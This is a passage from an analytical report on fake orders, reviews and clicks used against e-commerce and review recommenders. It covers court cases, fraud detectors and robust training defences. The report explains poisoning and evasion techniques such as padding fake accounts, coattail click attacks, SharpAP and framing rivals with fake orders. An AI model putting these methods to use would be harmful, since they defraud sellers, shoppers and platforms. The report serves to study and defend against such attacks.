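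Police in Yongkang, also in Zhejiang, investigated a larger business of the same type. According to 浙江法治报 (2024), three men set up a website called "tom and jerry" that sold followers, comments and likes on several social and short-video services. The website took more than 500,000 orders in a little over a year and could complete an order within minutes. Most customers were new sellers on short-video services or young people who hoped to become influencers. Police had arrested all three men by April 2024.

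Li, who ran a similar business for Taobao shops, received a much longer sentence than Dong did. His platform supplied teams of fake buyers, who ordered empty packages and left good reviews. By June 2014 he had made more than 900,000 yuan in profit from it. A court in Hangzhou sentenced him to five years and nine months in prison and fined him 920,000 yuan. Li said he knew he was breaking Taobao's rules but not that he was breaking the law.

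These cases show that false engagement is cheap and easy to order, but not how it affected recommendations, because a view counter can rise without a model learning anything from the views. A limited search found no court case from 2026 or earlier in which someone had used false records to demote a creator or type of content.

### Protests against large sellers

The closest case to an attack on a whole class of sellers took place in October 2011 on Taobao Mall, Alibaba's site for established brands. After Taobao announced that it would raise the annual fee from 6,000 yuan to 30,000 or 60,000, small sellers attacked large ones. China Daily's *Vendors rebel against Taobao Mall changes* (2011) reports that they placed huge orders, cancelled them straight after payment and left bad comments to lower their targets' satisfaction ratings. One participant, who sold wedding dresses, believed that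 Taobao wanted to force small sellers out.

The attack was effective because Taobao guaranteed refunds within seven days, whatever the customer's reason, and penalised sellers who refused. According to Shanghai Daily's *Taobao chaos after fee-rise protest*, the attack forced sellers to suspend trading, and Taobao Mall's president said dozens were affected. The attackers also left bad scores that affected the victims' reliability ratings. Shanghai Daily's *Tricky balancing act for Taobao Mall* reports that the campaign lasted four days and that most normal business had resumed by the Saturday.

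The number of attackers is uncertain. *China vendors 'riot' online over Taobao fee hike* (2011), citing a Beijing newspaper, puts it at nearly 40,000. But *Trouble at Tmall Over Higher Service Fees*, published on Alibaba's own news site, Alizila, attributes the attacks to thousands of merchants and says 40,000 people gathered under the protest's name the next day. Caixin's *Angry Vendors, Jack Ma and a Chinese Cyberwar* (2011) reports that the protesters' voice-chat forum grew to more than 60,000 speakers and listeners, many of whom may never have placed an order.

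*China's Alibaba delays fee hike after web protest* (2011) reports that Alibaba responded to the protest by postponing a fee increase for some sellers and promising to invest 1.8 billion yuan in Taobao Mall, partly to help small sellers. Two months later, Taobao accused the protesters of being sellers it had punished for illegal trading, according to China Daily (2011).

Shanghai Daily's *Taobao founder in threat to shut up shop after attack campaign* describes another campaign, in which an "Anti-Taobao Alliance" of angry sellers opposed a new search-ranking rule. The old rule had favoured products whose listings were about to expire, or shops with high credibility scores. The new one combined credibility with delivery speed, customers' comments and other factors. Taobao said this gave more than 250,000 smaller shops 50% more business opportunities, while the protesters said it favoured large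 and rich sellers.

Alliance members ordered all of a shop's stock and cancelled the orders a few days later, so nobody else could buy it in the meantime. They also clicked repeatedly on other sellers' adverts to raise those sellers' costs, and many of the sellers cancelled the adverts. Both methods took a seller's products out of view without changing how any model scored them.

Neither campaign is a documented case of group demotion. The reports on Taobao Mall describe harm to the brands that received the false orders. They don't give search positions for other large brands, so a wider effect is possible, but there is no evidence for it.

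### Which system the attackers misled

None of these cases proves that false records misled a trained model. The last column gives whatever evidence there is on that point.

| Case | False record | What it misled | Evidence about a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plagiarism checkers, Nanjing | 1,500 orders | Rule against fake sales | None; extra sales would normally raise a shop's rank |
| Umbrella seller, Zhejiang | Refunded orders and bad reviews | Shoppers, and possibly the search ranking | Fell one place, but the cause is unknown |
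| Pressure cooker and sportswear shops | Infringement complaints | Complaints process | None |
| Extortion of 98 sellers | Complaints | Complaints process | None |
| Amazon UK seller (unproven) | Orders, ratings and counterfeit claims | Process for suspending accounts | None |
| Rosenberg and others, United States | None needed | Nobody; insiders took bribes | None |
| Tencent services, Chongqing | Clicks, views and reads | Public counters | Possible, but no ranks reported |
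| Short-video services, Yongkang | Followers, comments and likes | Public counters | Possible, but no ranks reported |
| Li's platform for Taobao shops | Orders and good reviews | Shoppers and credibility scores | Possible, but no ranks reported |
| Taobao Mall, 2011 | Orders, refund demands and bad scores | Refund rule and reliability ratings | None |
| Anti-Taobao Alliance | Orders and clicks on adverts | Stock records and advertising charges | None |

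### Why most of the known attacks are crude

A case usually begins when a victim notices something odd, so careless attacks are more likely to be recorded. Song first suspected a fault in his umbrellas and went to his warehouse to check them. He became suspicious of the reviews because they complained of rust on old-fashioned umbrellas, which he didn't sell. He contacted one of the buyers, who admitted that someone had asked them to leave the review. If the reviewers had described the right umbrella and kept quiet about the request, he might have kept looking for a fault.

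Crude attacks also make losses easier to prove. A search penalty or a listing deletion happens on a known date, so a court can compare sales before and after it. A seller who slips from third place to ninth over several months may have been attacked or may have faced better competition, and outsiders can't inspect the training data to find out which.

The National Law Review describes a more careful method in a case from China's market regulator. The offender used stolen trade secrets to help build an automated order-brushing platform that could tailor the fake orders to each job. The regulator considered it faster and more harmful than ordinary brushing. The false orders still inflated sales figures, though, and the authorities didn't have to establish what a ranking model had learned from them.

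Group demotion would be even harder to discover. A seller who loses rank because of false records about somebody else receives no strange orders, bad reviews or penalty notices, and so has nothing to take to the police. Each seller's loss might also be too small to justify going to court, even if the group's total loss was large. The platform could test for group demotion, but it would first have to suspect an attack. The absence of court cases is therefore only weak evidence that group demotion has never happened.

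## Detecting false accounts and records

A platform can remove false records before it trains its model, which Wang and colleagues call filtering, or it can train the model so that the records it misses do less damage. Filtering works only if false records differ detectably from genuine ones. A simple classifier that Fang and colleagues tried on Yelp data removed most of their attack's effect, but the target's hit ratio was still about 30 times what it was before the attack.

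Recall is the share of fakes that a detector catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. Good scores on both often depend on knowing what to look for. Early hand-made attacks followed fixed patterns, and defenders could spot them once they had worked those patterns out. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Inference of Suspicious Co-Visitation and Co-Rating Behaviors and Abnormality Forensics*, observe that most detection methods still assume some prior knowledge of the attack.

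### Ratings that disagree with everyone else's

A fake account has to give its target an unusual rating, or it would change nothing. A measure from the 2000s, rating deviation from mean agreement, looks for this:

deviation of user u = (1/Nᵤ) × Σ |rᵤᵢ − r̄ᵢ| / nᵢ

Here Nᵤ is the number of items the user has rated, rᵤᵢ is the user's rating of item i, r̄ᵢ is that item's average rating and nᵢ is the number of ratings it has. Dividing by nᵢ gives more weight to disagreements about items with few ratings, where one false rating does the most damage.

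Suppose a toaster has 100 ratings, a lamp has 50 and a kettle has 10, all averaging 4 stars. A genuine shopper gives them 5, 3 and 4 stars, so her deviation is (1/100 + 1/50 + 0)/3, or 0.01. A fake account gives them 4, 4 and 1 stars, so its deviation is (0 + 0 + 3/10)/3, or 0.1, ten times as high.

The average attack described earlier defeats this measure by padding. If the fake account also rates 27 other products at their averages, its deviation drops to 0.01, the same as the shopper's. The measure also misses attacks on products that already have many ratings. If the kettle had 300 ratings, the fake account's deviation would be 0.003 even without padding. By this measure, an honest customer who dislikes a new product that others liked looks like an attacker.

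### Accounts that are too much alike

Fake accounts generated by the same method tend to resemble each other more than real users do. Principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which users differ most, such as a taste for comedies as opposed to horror films, can detect them. Real users' ratings partly follow these directions, but the ratings of fake accounts with randomly chosen fillers don't, even though those accounts resemble each other. The detector therefore flags the accounts that contribute least to the main directions.

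In 2014, Gao and colleagues published a related method that groups similar accounts and ignores ratings from suspicious groups. On MovieLens data, fake accounts shifted an ordinary recommender's predictions by 30% to 40% and the protected recommender's by 5% to 10%.

Both detection methods depend on fake accounts being poorly disguised. Bandwagon attacks fill out their accounts with popular items, which makes the accounts' tastes look more like those of real users. Later attacks such as RAGAN take evasion into account when searching for false records to inject.

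### Dense blocks and borrowed popularity

Fake accounts working together have to act on the same targets, however well each one is disguised. In a network where accounts and items are points and each click or rating is a link, this produces a small region with unusually many links. Ten accounts that all click the same ten products form 100 links among 20 points, or five links per point. If each account had clicked ten products that none of the others clicked, there would be 100 links among 110 points, or fewer than one per point.

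FRAUDAR, a detector from 2016, searches for the set of accounts and items with the highest

density = total weight of the links inside the set ÷ number of accounts and items in it

One detection method starts with the whole network of accounts and items and repeatedly removes whichever one contributes least to the network's density, until nothing remains. It then flags the densest set found along the way as suspicious. To prevent attackers from disguising fake accounts with clicks on bestsellers, the method gives links to popular items less weight. A link to an item with d links weighs 1/log(d + 5), so a link to a product with ten clicks weighs 0.37 and one to a product with 10,000 clicks weighs 0.11.

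Fraudsters on Taobao clicked bestsellers to promote other products as well as to disguise themselves. In the "Ride Item's Coattails" attack, groups of accounts click both popular products and a poor one, so that the recommender learns a false connection and suggests the poor product to the popular ones' customers. This is much like the false joint visits that researchers tested on YouTube and eBay. The first published detector for the attack, RICD, appeared in *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021). It looks for groups in which nearly every account has clicked nearly every product.

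*Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which has co-authors at Alibaba, compared detectors on two sets of real clicks that experts had partly labelled. One set came from Taobao and had about 3.1 million links between customers and products, and the other came from a public competition.

| Detector | Taobao precision | Taobao recall | Competition precision | Competition recall |
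|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRAUDAR | 15% | 99% | 11% | 100% |
| RICD | 48% | 100% | 39% | 62% |
| Minimum-links rule | 84% | 78% | 51% | 84% |
| GFDN (the new method) | 93% | 98% | 62% | 88% |

The minimum-links rule keeps only accounts that have clicked at least a set number of the remaining products, and products clicked by at least a set number of the remaining accounts. It treats every click between these accounts and products as fake. GFDN applies the rule at many thresholds and records which accounts and products remain at each one. A neural network combines these results with other details, such as purchase counts, sorts the accounts into communities, and jointly classifies accounts and clicks.

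FRAUDAR flagged practically all the labelled Taobao clicks, real or fake. Its recall was almost complete, but its precision was 15%, about the same as the share of clicks that were fake. The simple rule did far better, though Yu and colleagues tried many thresholds and reported the best. Most of GFDN's advantage came from the features based on this rule. Without them, its F1 score on the Taobao data fell from 0.95 to 0.69, while removing the community information lowered it only to 0.94.

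Methods that look for dense blocks are weakest against attacks on obscure products. Yu and colleagues found that RICD and the minimum-links rule missed many false clicks on products with few links. A new product may need only a handful of clicks to gain a false connection, which is too few to form a dense block.

### Actions that are too well timed

Hired accounts often work through the same list of jobs in the same few hours. CopyCatch, which Facebook developed to find false "likes", looks for groups of at least n accounts that liked most of the same m pages, and liked each page within the same short window. Genuine fans may like the same pages, but rarely at the same times. An attacker can avoid the detector by using fewer accounts at a time or spreading the work over months, which makes the attack slower and more expensive.

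Other detectors track one item's ratings over time. *Detection of Shilling Attack Based on T-distribution on the Dynamic Time Intervals* (2019) tests one such detector on simulated attacks. The detector adjusts the length of its time windows to the data, because fixed windows can split a large attack into pieces too small to stand out. With 50 fake accounts, its detection rate was 0.97, compared with 0.59 for an earlier method with fixed windows. It generally detected promotion attacks better than demotion attacks. The gap was widest with ten fake accounts per attack, when it caught 99% of promotion attacks and 91% of demotion attacks.

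### Review text, and a test on real accounts

Text detectors look for wording typical of fake reviews, such as vague praise or repeated phrases. Language models have made these signs less reliable, because attacks such as RAGAN can vary the style from one fake review to the next.

Irem Onder of the University of Massachusetts Amherst compared text with behaviour in about five million Yelp reviews by 1.6 million people. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Yelp study finds reviewer behavior outperforms text as an anomaly signal*, two standard outlier-detection methods flagged 5,901 accounts. These accounts averaged 9.2 reviews in their busiest two weeks, compared with 1.5 for ordinary users. Onder's comparison group was people whom Yelp had recognised as "Elite" reviewers for at least three years.

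She then trained models to tell the two groups apart. One that used behaviour scored 0.88, and another that used DistilBERT, a small language model that reads the text, scored 0.71. A perfect score is 1, and guessing scores about 0.5 if the groups are the same size. Combining the two raised the score only to 0.90.

The comparison is biased towards behaviour, because the suspicious group was defined by unusual behaviour. Nobody had verified that the flagged accounts were fraudulent. The reviews end in January 2022, before most people had access to chatbots, so the text model may do worse on newer fake reviews.

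Onder's study at least used real accounts. In their survey *Attacks and Detections in Recommender Systems*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) find that defences rarely deal with the unlabelled data that platforms have. Yu and colleagues used expert labels for their Taobao test. In a second test, on ratings between Bitcoin traders, they simulated the attack and set the share of fake accounts at 30%, and a detector that succeeds in such a test has learned to recognise the researchers' own fakes.

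Screening for machine-written text may also flag honest reviewers. Yi Cao of George Mason University told Scripps News that Yelp reportedly uses an algorithm to look for AI-generated language. A genuine complaint that a customer tidied up with a chatbot could show the same signs of AI use as a paid review.

### Shared devices, addresses and payments

A platform can also see data that outsiders can't, such as which accounts share a phone, internet address or bank card. These links are harder to disguise than ratings because each new identity costs money. *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform* (Watson, Matherly and Kirmani, 2026) quotes a public Yelp warning that gives several positive reviews from one internet address as an example of suspicious activity.

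Accounts can also share connections for innocent reasons, such as when a family uses one payment card or students in a hall of residence use the same internet address. Platforms seldom publish tests of these signals because the details would help attackers.

Hiring real people defeats this method most directly. *Towards Trustworthy AI-Empowered Real-Time Bidding for Online Advertisement Auctioning* (2022) describes companies that recruit crowds of workers to click on a rival's adverts and run up its costs. Each worker makes a few clicks on their own device, and according to the paper, these clicks can't be distinguished from normal ones. The people paid to leave bad reviews of Song's umbrellas were also real buyers. The police traced those payments, but a shopping platform may not be able to do the same.

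### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Suppose that 1% of a million accounts are fake, and that a detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of genuine accounts. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes. But it also flags 19,800 of the 990,000 genuine accounts, so only about a third of its flags are right. In general

precision = p × r / [p × r + (1 − p) × f]

where p is the share of accounts that are fake, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. The same detector gives very different results as p changes:

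| Accounts that are fake | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 19,980 | 5% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 18,000 | 84% |

Published precision figures are therefore hard to apply elsewhere. GFDN had a precision of 93% on Taobao data in which 15% of the labelled clicks were fake. Its results imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.4% of genuine clicks. If only 1% of clicks were fake, the same error rates would give a precision of about 42%.

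Running the 29,300 flagged accounts through a second, independent detector with the same error rates would raise precision to 96%, because it would flag 9,025 fakes and only 396 genuine accounts. In practice the two detectors' errors overlap, because a keen, genuine reviewer who posts in bursts may also rate unusual products and share a computer.

The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the platform does next. Leaving 19,800 genuine accounts out of the training data would stop 2% of genuine users from influencing the model, though most would never notice. Closing their accounts or withholding a seller's income is far more serious, and would call for a stricter threshold or a human check.

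### Who gets flagged by mistake

An overall false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a fifth of the genuine accounts are new, and the detector wrongly flags 6% of new accounts and 1% of established ones. The overall rate is still 2%, but new accounts receive 11,880 of the 19,800 wrong flags, or 60%.

Detectors are likely to mistake honest people with short histories for false accounts, because a few ratings provide little evidence. In Yelp data that Watson and colleagues used as a baseline, 43% of reviews gave five stars. If honest people give five stars at that rate and their ratings are independent of each other, a rule that flags anyone who has given only five stars would flag 43% of those with one review, 8% of those with three and almost nobody with ten.

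New businesses face a similar problem, because a suspicious-looking run of five-star reviews may be honest. Among businesses that Yelp had publicly accused of manipulating reviews, 22% had started with five five-star reviews in a row. An average business would start this way by chance 1.5% of the time, but an excellent one, where 80% of honest customers give five stars, would do so 33% of the time.

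Among long-term Elite reviewers, 15.3% were also above Onder's cut-off. That is about 7,100 people, more than the 5,901 accounts she had flagged as suspicious. A platform that acted on this cut-off alone would probably punish many of its most active contributors, although Elite status doesn't prove that they are honest.

Wrongly flagging reviewers also harms the businesses they reviewed. In Onder's data, flagged accounts had written 5.2% of the reviews at an average casual restaurant. A restaurant with 1,000 reviews could lose that share without much effect, but one with ten could lose a tenth of its reviews if the detector misjudged one customer.

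None of the detector tests described here gives separate error rates for new accounts or small shops, and the labels used in a test can make those rates impossible to calculate. Yu and colleagues labelled every click as genuine if the account or product involved had no other clicks, so their test can't measure how well a detector judges the shortest histories. A proper test would need confirmed genuine and false cases among both new and established users, and would compare the share of genuine accounts flagged in each group.

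### What removal figures measure

Platforms often publish the number of reviews they remove. Watson and colleagues, citing the companies' 2025 reports, put the share at up to 9% of submitted reviews in a typical year at Yelp and Tripadvisor. They also quote an industry estimate that about 30% of online reviews are fake. The two figures don't contradict each other, because many combinations of fraud and error lead to the same removal rate:

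| Reviews that are fake | Fakes removed | Genuine reviews removed | Total removed | Fakes left, per 100 submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85% | 5% | 9% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 90% | 0% | 9% | 1 |
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 9% | 21 |

In the first case, more than half of the removed reviews are genuine, and in the last, the platform misses most of the fakes. A rise in removals could mean more fraud, a better detector or a stricter threshold. Filters also reclassify reviews, so removed ones may reappear.

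According to Tripadvisor's 2023 report, as cited by Watson and colleagues, algorithms can stop about 75% of fake reviews before anyone sees them. Calculating this share requires the total number of fakes, but a company can count only those it eventually found. To estimate the share independently, investigators would need to check a random sample of the reviews that the filter had accepted.

Removing a review from public view doesn't necessarily remove its influence on a ranking. The platform may have already trained the model on it, or may keep it in the training data. Figures for removed reviews also don't cover false clicks and orders.

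### Yelp's public alerts

Since 2012, Yelp has put a public warning on the pages of some businesses, usually for 90 days, and excluded the reviews that prompted the warning from the displayed average. Watson and colleagues studied all 4,963 businesses that received a warning between 2012 and 2023. They compared the ratings in new reviews of these businesses with those for a baseline group that probably contained little fraud, and allowed for lasting differences between businesses.

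The ratings were consistently higher than expected for about two and a half years before an alert. The gap peaked at 0.32 stars two quarters before the alert, fell to zero when the alert appeared, and stayed near zero for the next three years.

If the rise came from fake reviews, Yelp took a long time to act on many of these businesses. The fall is harder to interpret. Watson and colleagues describe it as a penalty, but ratings fell only to their normal level, which is what would happen if the fake reviews stopped. Businesses might also have stopped buying them even without an alert. Yelp doesn't disclose how it chooses which businesses receive alerts, and Watson and colleagues didn't compare these businesses with similar offenders that Yelp left alone.

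A single case can distort the alert statistics. Chains made up 10.4% of the alerted businesses but 7.4% of the baseline, although earlier research had found them less likely to cheat. Daniels reports in *Yelp Fake Reviews* that in February 2020 Yelp put alerts on more than 200 branches of the burger chain Burgerim. Its head office had offered influencers a free meal for five-star reviews. If the data count those branches as chains, leaving out 200 of them would lower chains' share of the alerted businesses to about 6.6%. The Burgerim case may also account for the jump in alerts that month, for which Watson and colleagues had no explanation.

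They also showed 303 people a café's Yelp page, with or without an alert. The alert lowered people's average interest in visiting from 4.8 to 4.3 on a seven-point scale, and the share who read any reviews fell from 78% to 65%. But it raised their rating of Yelp's integrity from 4.5 to 5.2. According to Scripps News, Cao's study also found that alerts damaged businesses' reputations and reduced customers' trust in them.

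Yelp users who had reviewed a business during an alert later wrote longer reviews of other businesses, with about one extra word per 141. Those reviews also received about a third more usefulness votes, after adjusting for their age. Watson and colleagues take this as a sign of better quality, though a review can be long and voted useful without being true.

### Penalties that a rival can provoke

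More accurate detection wouldn't solve reverse brushing. In the Nanjing case, Taobao correctly identified the orders as fake but blamed the wrong party. Even a perfect detector would have led to the same mistake, because the records don't show who paid for the orders.

Yelp's alerts have a similar weakness. About 65% of the alerted businesses received a warning for suspicious activity, such as a group of positive reviews from one address. That is evidence that someone faked the reviews, but Daniels notes that a competitor or another outsider may be responsible rather than the owner. Cao told Scripps News that Yelp relies substantially on reports from consumers and business owners, so a rival could also report the fakes. The other 35% received a warning that someone had offered payment or other incentives for reviews. This can be stronger evidence, as with the letter from Burgerim's head office,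 but only if the platform establishes who made the offer.

A platform can reduce the danger of rivals framing sellers by deciding separately whether to ignore a suspicious record and whether to punish the business that appears to benefit from it. Ignoring false orders makes them worthless to a seller who bought them and does little harm to a seller who didn't. A fine, a public warning or a lower search rank gives rivals a reason to frame a seller, so it requires evidence of who arranged the orders. But if the platform never punishes anyone, a seller who buys fake orders risks only the money spent on them.

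## Training and ranking methods that limit the effect of false records

No detector catches every false record, so platforms also need ways to reduce the damage from those that reach the training data. Some methods change how the model learns, which Wang and colleagues call robust training. A platform can also adjust the ranking afterwards, for example by reserving some places for sellers the model ranked low.

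### Robust losses and trimming

In ordinary training, a rating three stars away from the prediction pulls on the model three times as hard as a rating one star away. The Huber loss, which dates from 1964, limits this pull. It grows with the square of the error e up to a chosen distance δ, and more slowly beyond it:

loss = e² if |e| ≤ δ, otherwise 2δ|e| − δ²

Suppose ten customers give a kettle 4 stars and two fake accounts give it 1. Minimising the squared error gives the average, 3.5 stars, while minimising the Huber loss with δ = 1 gives 3.8. If the attacker instead adds six 3-star ratings, both methods give about 3.6, because every rating is within one star of that estimate and the Huber loss only limits the effect of ratings further away.

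Trimming discards suspicious records. A method called TRIM trains the model, keeps the records that fit it best, retrains on those and repeats. The platform has to decide in advance how many records to discard, and some of the discarded records may be honest. If two of ten genuine buyers give the kettle 1 star because theirs leaked and the rest give it 4, discarding the fifth of the ratings that fit worst raises its average from 3.4 to 4.

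Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, tested these methods on models that predict a number, such as a house price, rather than on rankers. Their simulated attacker didn't know which defence the model used, and weighed the damage from false records against the risk of detection. When the attacker gave most weight to avoiding detection, Huber, TRIM and a third method usually left the model less accurate than it was with no defence. When the attacker considered only damage, some defences helped only while false records made up less than about 15% of the data.

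Trimming probably fails because enough false records shift the model towards them, so the genuine records have the larger errors and trimming discards them. In one artificial example, TRIM began to fail when about 24% of records were false, even though it was given the exact number of records to remove.

Attacks on recommenders rarely reach 24% of all records, but they can exceed that share of a single item's records. In the Yelp simulation described earlier, 58 fake accounts rated each target, while an average business had 20 genuine ratings. About three-quarters of an average target's ratings would be false, and trimming might keep those and remove the genuine ones.

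A small set of records known to be genuine helps with this problem. A method called DUTI uses such a set to find the records that do the most harm. It performed well on most of the datasets it was tested on but poorly on one set of house prices. A marketplace would have to pay people to check the trusted records, and new sellers would hardly appear in them.

### Adversarial training

False records do their damage by moving the vectors that represent users and items. Adversarial training makes the model's predictions less sensitive to such movements. At each step, it finds the small change to the vectors that would hurt the predictions most, then trains the model to predict well despite that change:

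total loss = L(Θ) + λ × L(Θ + Δ)

L is the ordinary training loss, Θ stands for the vectors, and Δ is the most damaging change of size ε or less. λ sets the weight of the second term. The original version for recommenders, APR, uses the same limit ε for every user. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) warns that a limit large enough to protect vulnerable users may worsen recommendations for other users.

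*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) proposed PamaCF, a version of adversarial collaborative filtering that allows larger changes for users with longer vectors. A user whose vector has average length gets half of the maximum change, and one whose vector is twice as long gets 73%.

They compared it with other defences on Gowalla, a dataset of places people visited. For matrix factorisation, the table gives recall in lists of 20 and the target item's hit ratio in lists of 50. Rev is an optimised attack. Denoising is meant to remove accidental interactions, and GraphRfi reduces the influence of accounts that look fake.

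| Training method | Recall, clean data | Recall under Rev | Target's hit ratio, random attack | Target's hit ratio, Rev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.35% | 10.70% | 0.148% | 0.246% |
| Denoising | 10.48% | 10.57% | 0.200% | 0.355% |
| GraphRfi | 10.43% | 10.50% | 0.159% | 0.206% |
| APR | 13.06% | 13.13% | 0.201% | 0.261% |
| PamaCF | 13.48% | 13.61% | 0.070% | 0.079% |

PamaCF improved accuracy and cut the attacks' success by half or more. Under one optimised attack, APR lowered the target's hit ratio from 0.201% to 0.034%. Under another, APR improved accuracy, but the target's hit ratio was slightly higher than with ordinary training, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. Accurate recommendations overall are therefore weak evidence that a model resists promotion of one item.

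The attacks were also weak, since Rev got the target recommended to only about one user in 400. The gain on clean data may be partly an artefact. The ordinary model's NDCG, which measures how near the top the wanted items are, was 7.2% on clean data and 8.2% under Rev. An attack shouldn't improve a recommender by a seventh, so the ordinary model may have had poor settings in the clean test.

Adversarial training takes extra computation at every step, because the system has to find the damaging change before it can train against it. Zhang and colleagues found that making the change larger improved users' recommendations up to a limit, which differed from user to user, and then made them much worse.

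A more recent attack method, SharpAP, reduces the benefit. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed it as an addition to existing attacks in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*. An ordinary attacker optimises false records against one surrogate model. SharpAP looks for a slightly altered surrogate on which the records work worst, then improves them against that one, so they are more likely to work on an unknown model.

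The test used MovieLens-1M, apparently with 60 fake accounts, or about 1% of users. The defences were a filter based on principal component analysis (PCA), PamaCF, and APT, in which the platform adds its own fake users to make the model more robust. The table gives the target items' hit ratio in top-ten lists for two recommenders, BPR and LightGCN.

| Attack and recommender | No defence | PCA filter | APT | PamaCF |
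|---|---|---|---|---|
| RevAdv, BPR | 1.25% | 1.21% | 1.13% | 1.19% |
| RevAdv with SharpAP, BPR | 1.81% | 1.62% | 1.54% | 1.46% |
| RevAdv, LightGCN | 1.86% | 1.84% | 1.70% | 1.67% |
| RevAdv with SharpAP, LightGCN | 2.59% | 2.41% | 2.53% | 2.16% |

Every defence helped a little, but the improved attack still did better against PamaCF than the older attack did with no defence. Xie and colleagues also report that RevAdv alone raised the hit ratio in BPR by 16% over its clean level. If the target films were the same, the clean level was about 1.08%, and PamaCF removed slightly less than half of the improved attack's gain.

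The PCA filter performed poorly because SharpAP's fake accounts are scattered among the genuine users, unlike RevAdv's, which form tight clusters that a filter can find.

### Attackers who know the defence

SharpAP's attacker prepares for an unknown model, not a particular defence, and the attackers in the tests by Zhang and colleagues didn't know the defence either. An attacker who knew the defence could include adversarial training in the surrogate and search for false records that remain effective despite it. *IndirectAD* leaves open whether robust training would stop its attack, which uses very few accounts.

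The closest evidence comes from models that summarise text. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) tests a filter that flags training records with unusual influence on the model. With 10% of the data poisoned, the filter caught 90.4% of the false records, but only 73.8% when the attacker spread them evenly over all levels of influence. A separate test, run on the trained models, still identified every poisoned one. Recommenders may behave differently, but the result supports checking the trained model as well as the data.

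### Trust weights, caps and delays

A platform can weight each record by how far it trusts the source:

Σ wᵤᵢ (rᵤᵢ − qᵢ · pᵤ)² + penalty

where wᵤᵢ might be 1 for a verified purchase and 0.2 for any other rating. In the first kettle example, two fake one-star ratings lowered the item's value from 3 to 2.3. With these weights, the value would fall only to 2.8 if the fake accounts hadn't bought the kettle. If they had, it would fall to 2.3 as before.

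Verification makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it. Fake orders on Taobao cost about a dollar each in 2014, and the people who attacked Song's umbrellas placed real orders and then got refunds. A platform could give refunded orders less weight, but this would also affect orders from customers who returned faulty products.

GraphRfi learns its weights by estimating which accounts are fake. In the Gowalla test, it lowered the target's hit ratio under Rev by about a sixth and recall on clean data by 8%. On Yelp data, it reduced the hit ratio by a similar proportion, from 0.153% to 0.129%, with almost no loss of recall. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to mistakes about which users are genuine.

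A cap limits how much the records from any one account or day can count. Unlike the influence limiter described earlier, it doesn't require a history of useful ratings. If each account's records can count for at most 50 clicks in total, an account that clicks 1,000 times gains little. Attackers can respond by using more accounts, so a per-account cap works best where accounts are expensive to create.

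A daily cap on the orders a ranker counts mainly slows an attack down. Suppose a kettle sells 20 units a day, or 600 a month, and its seller wants to double the monthly total with 600 fake orders. Without a cap, the seller can add them all in one day. If the ranker counts at most 60 orders a day, the seller can add only 40 a day and needs 15 days. The longer attack gives detectors more evidence to find. But the same cap would also hide most of a real surge in demand, such as for umbrellas on the first wet day of autumn.

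A platform can delay training on a sale to allow time for refunds, complaints and investigations, for example by waiting until the returns period ends. It also has to keep the sale out of the model's inputs during the delay, because sales figures such as those in Amazon's ranker can change within hours. Delay doesn't help when false records take years to discover. Ratings of businesses that later received a Yelp alert were unusually high for about two and a half years beforehand, far longer than any shop could wait.

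The delay hurts new sellers most. With a seven-day wait, a product launched on Monday has no usable record until the following Monday, however well it sells. The experiments above didn't include caps or delays, so their benefit in a trained ranker is uncertain.

### Antidote data

A platform can also add false records of its own to improve fairness. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *FairRoad*, call these antidote data. Fang and Liu had earlier helped to design the influence-function attack, and FairRoad uses much the same mechanism with a different goal:

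choose the artificial users' ratings to minimise M(Θ*), where Θ* minimises the training loss on genuine and artificial ratings together

M is a measure of unfairness between two groups of users. One version measures how much the model underrates what one group wants relative to the other. If women and men both give a kettle an average of 4 stars, but the model predicts 3.5 for women and 4.2 for men, the errors are −0.5 and +0.2. The kettle's unfairness is the difference between them, 0.7, and the measure averages these differences over all items.

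As in the attacks, the calculation first allows fractional ratings and then converts them to whole stars, and it builds the artificial users one at a time. Unlike most attackers, the platform knows the full data and the model. Adding artificial users equal to 2% of the total reduced this kind of unfairness by 19% on Yelp data. On a synthetic dataset, the same share reduced overestimation, another kind of unfairness, by 31%.

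Measures of fairness can conflict, so an artificial rating that improves one may worsen another. When improving two measures requires opposing changes, Fang and colleagues remove the part of each change that works against the other. These tests dealt with ordinary bias in the data, not attacks. A platform would have to recalculate the artificial ratings after each attack and keep them out of the averages and sales counts that shoppers see.

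### Protecting a group

The defences so far mostly check accounts and records one by one, but group demotion works through features that sellers share. In the earlier illustration, 2,000 false visits to five new sellers lowered the model's learned purchase rate for all fifty from 5% to 4.17%. Capping each seller's weight in training at 300 visits would limit the fall to 4.52%.

A platform could also use the median of the sellers' own rates, which would stay close to 5% unless the attacker reached a large part of the group. But the median fails for very small sellers, because it is zero if most of them have had no sales yet.

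Fairness-regularised training adds a penalty for treating groups differently:

total loss = L + λ × | L for group 1 − L for group 2 |

In all four of Wang and Ge's comparisons, the attack widened the NDCG gap between men and women in the fairness-trained recommender, but left it smaller than the gap in the ordinary recommender after the attack. The fairness penalty can also reduce accuracy. Before any attack, it lowered NCF's NDCG on MovieLens by 16% for men and 13% for women, although both groups' scores rose in two of the other three cases.

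A penalty on the difference in loss between groups relies on group labels, which an attacker can falsify. Suppose the average loss is 0.5 for men and 0.6 for 100 women, so the penalty pushes the model to serve women better. An attacker adds 50 fake accounts labelled as women, with tastes so predictable that their average loss is 0.3. The average for women falls to 0.5, the measured gap disappears, and the penalty stops helping the real women, whose loss is still 0.6.

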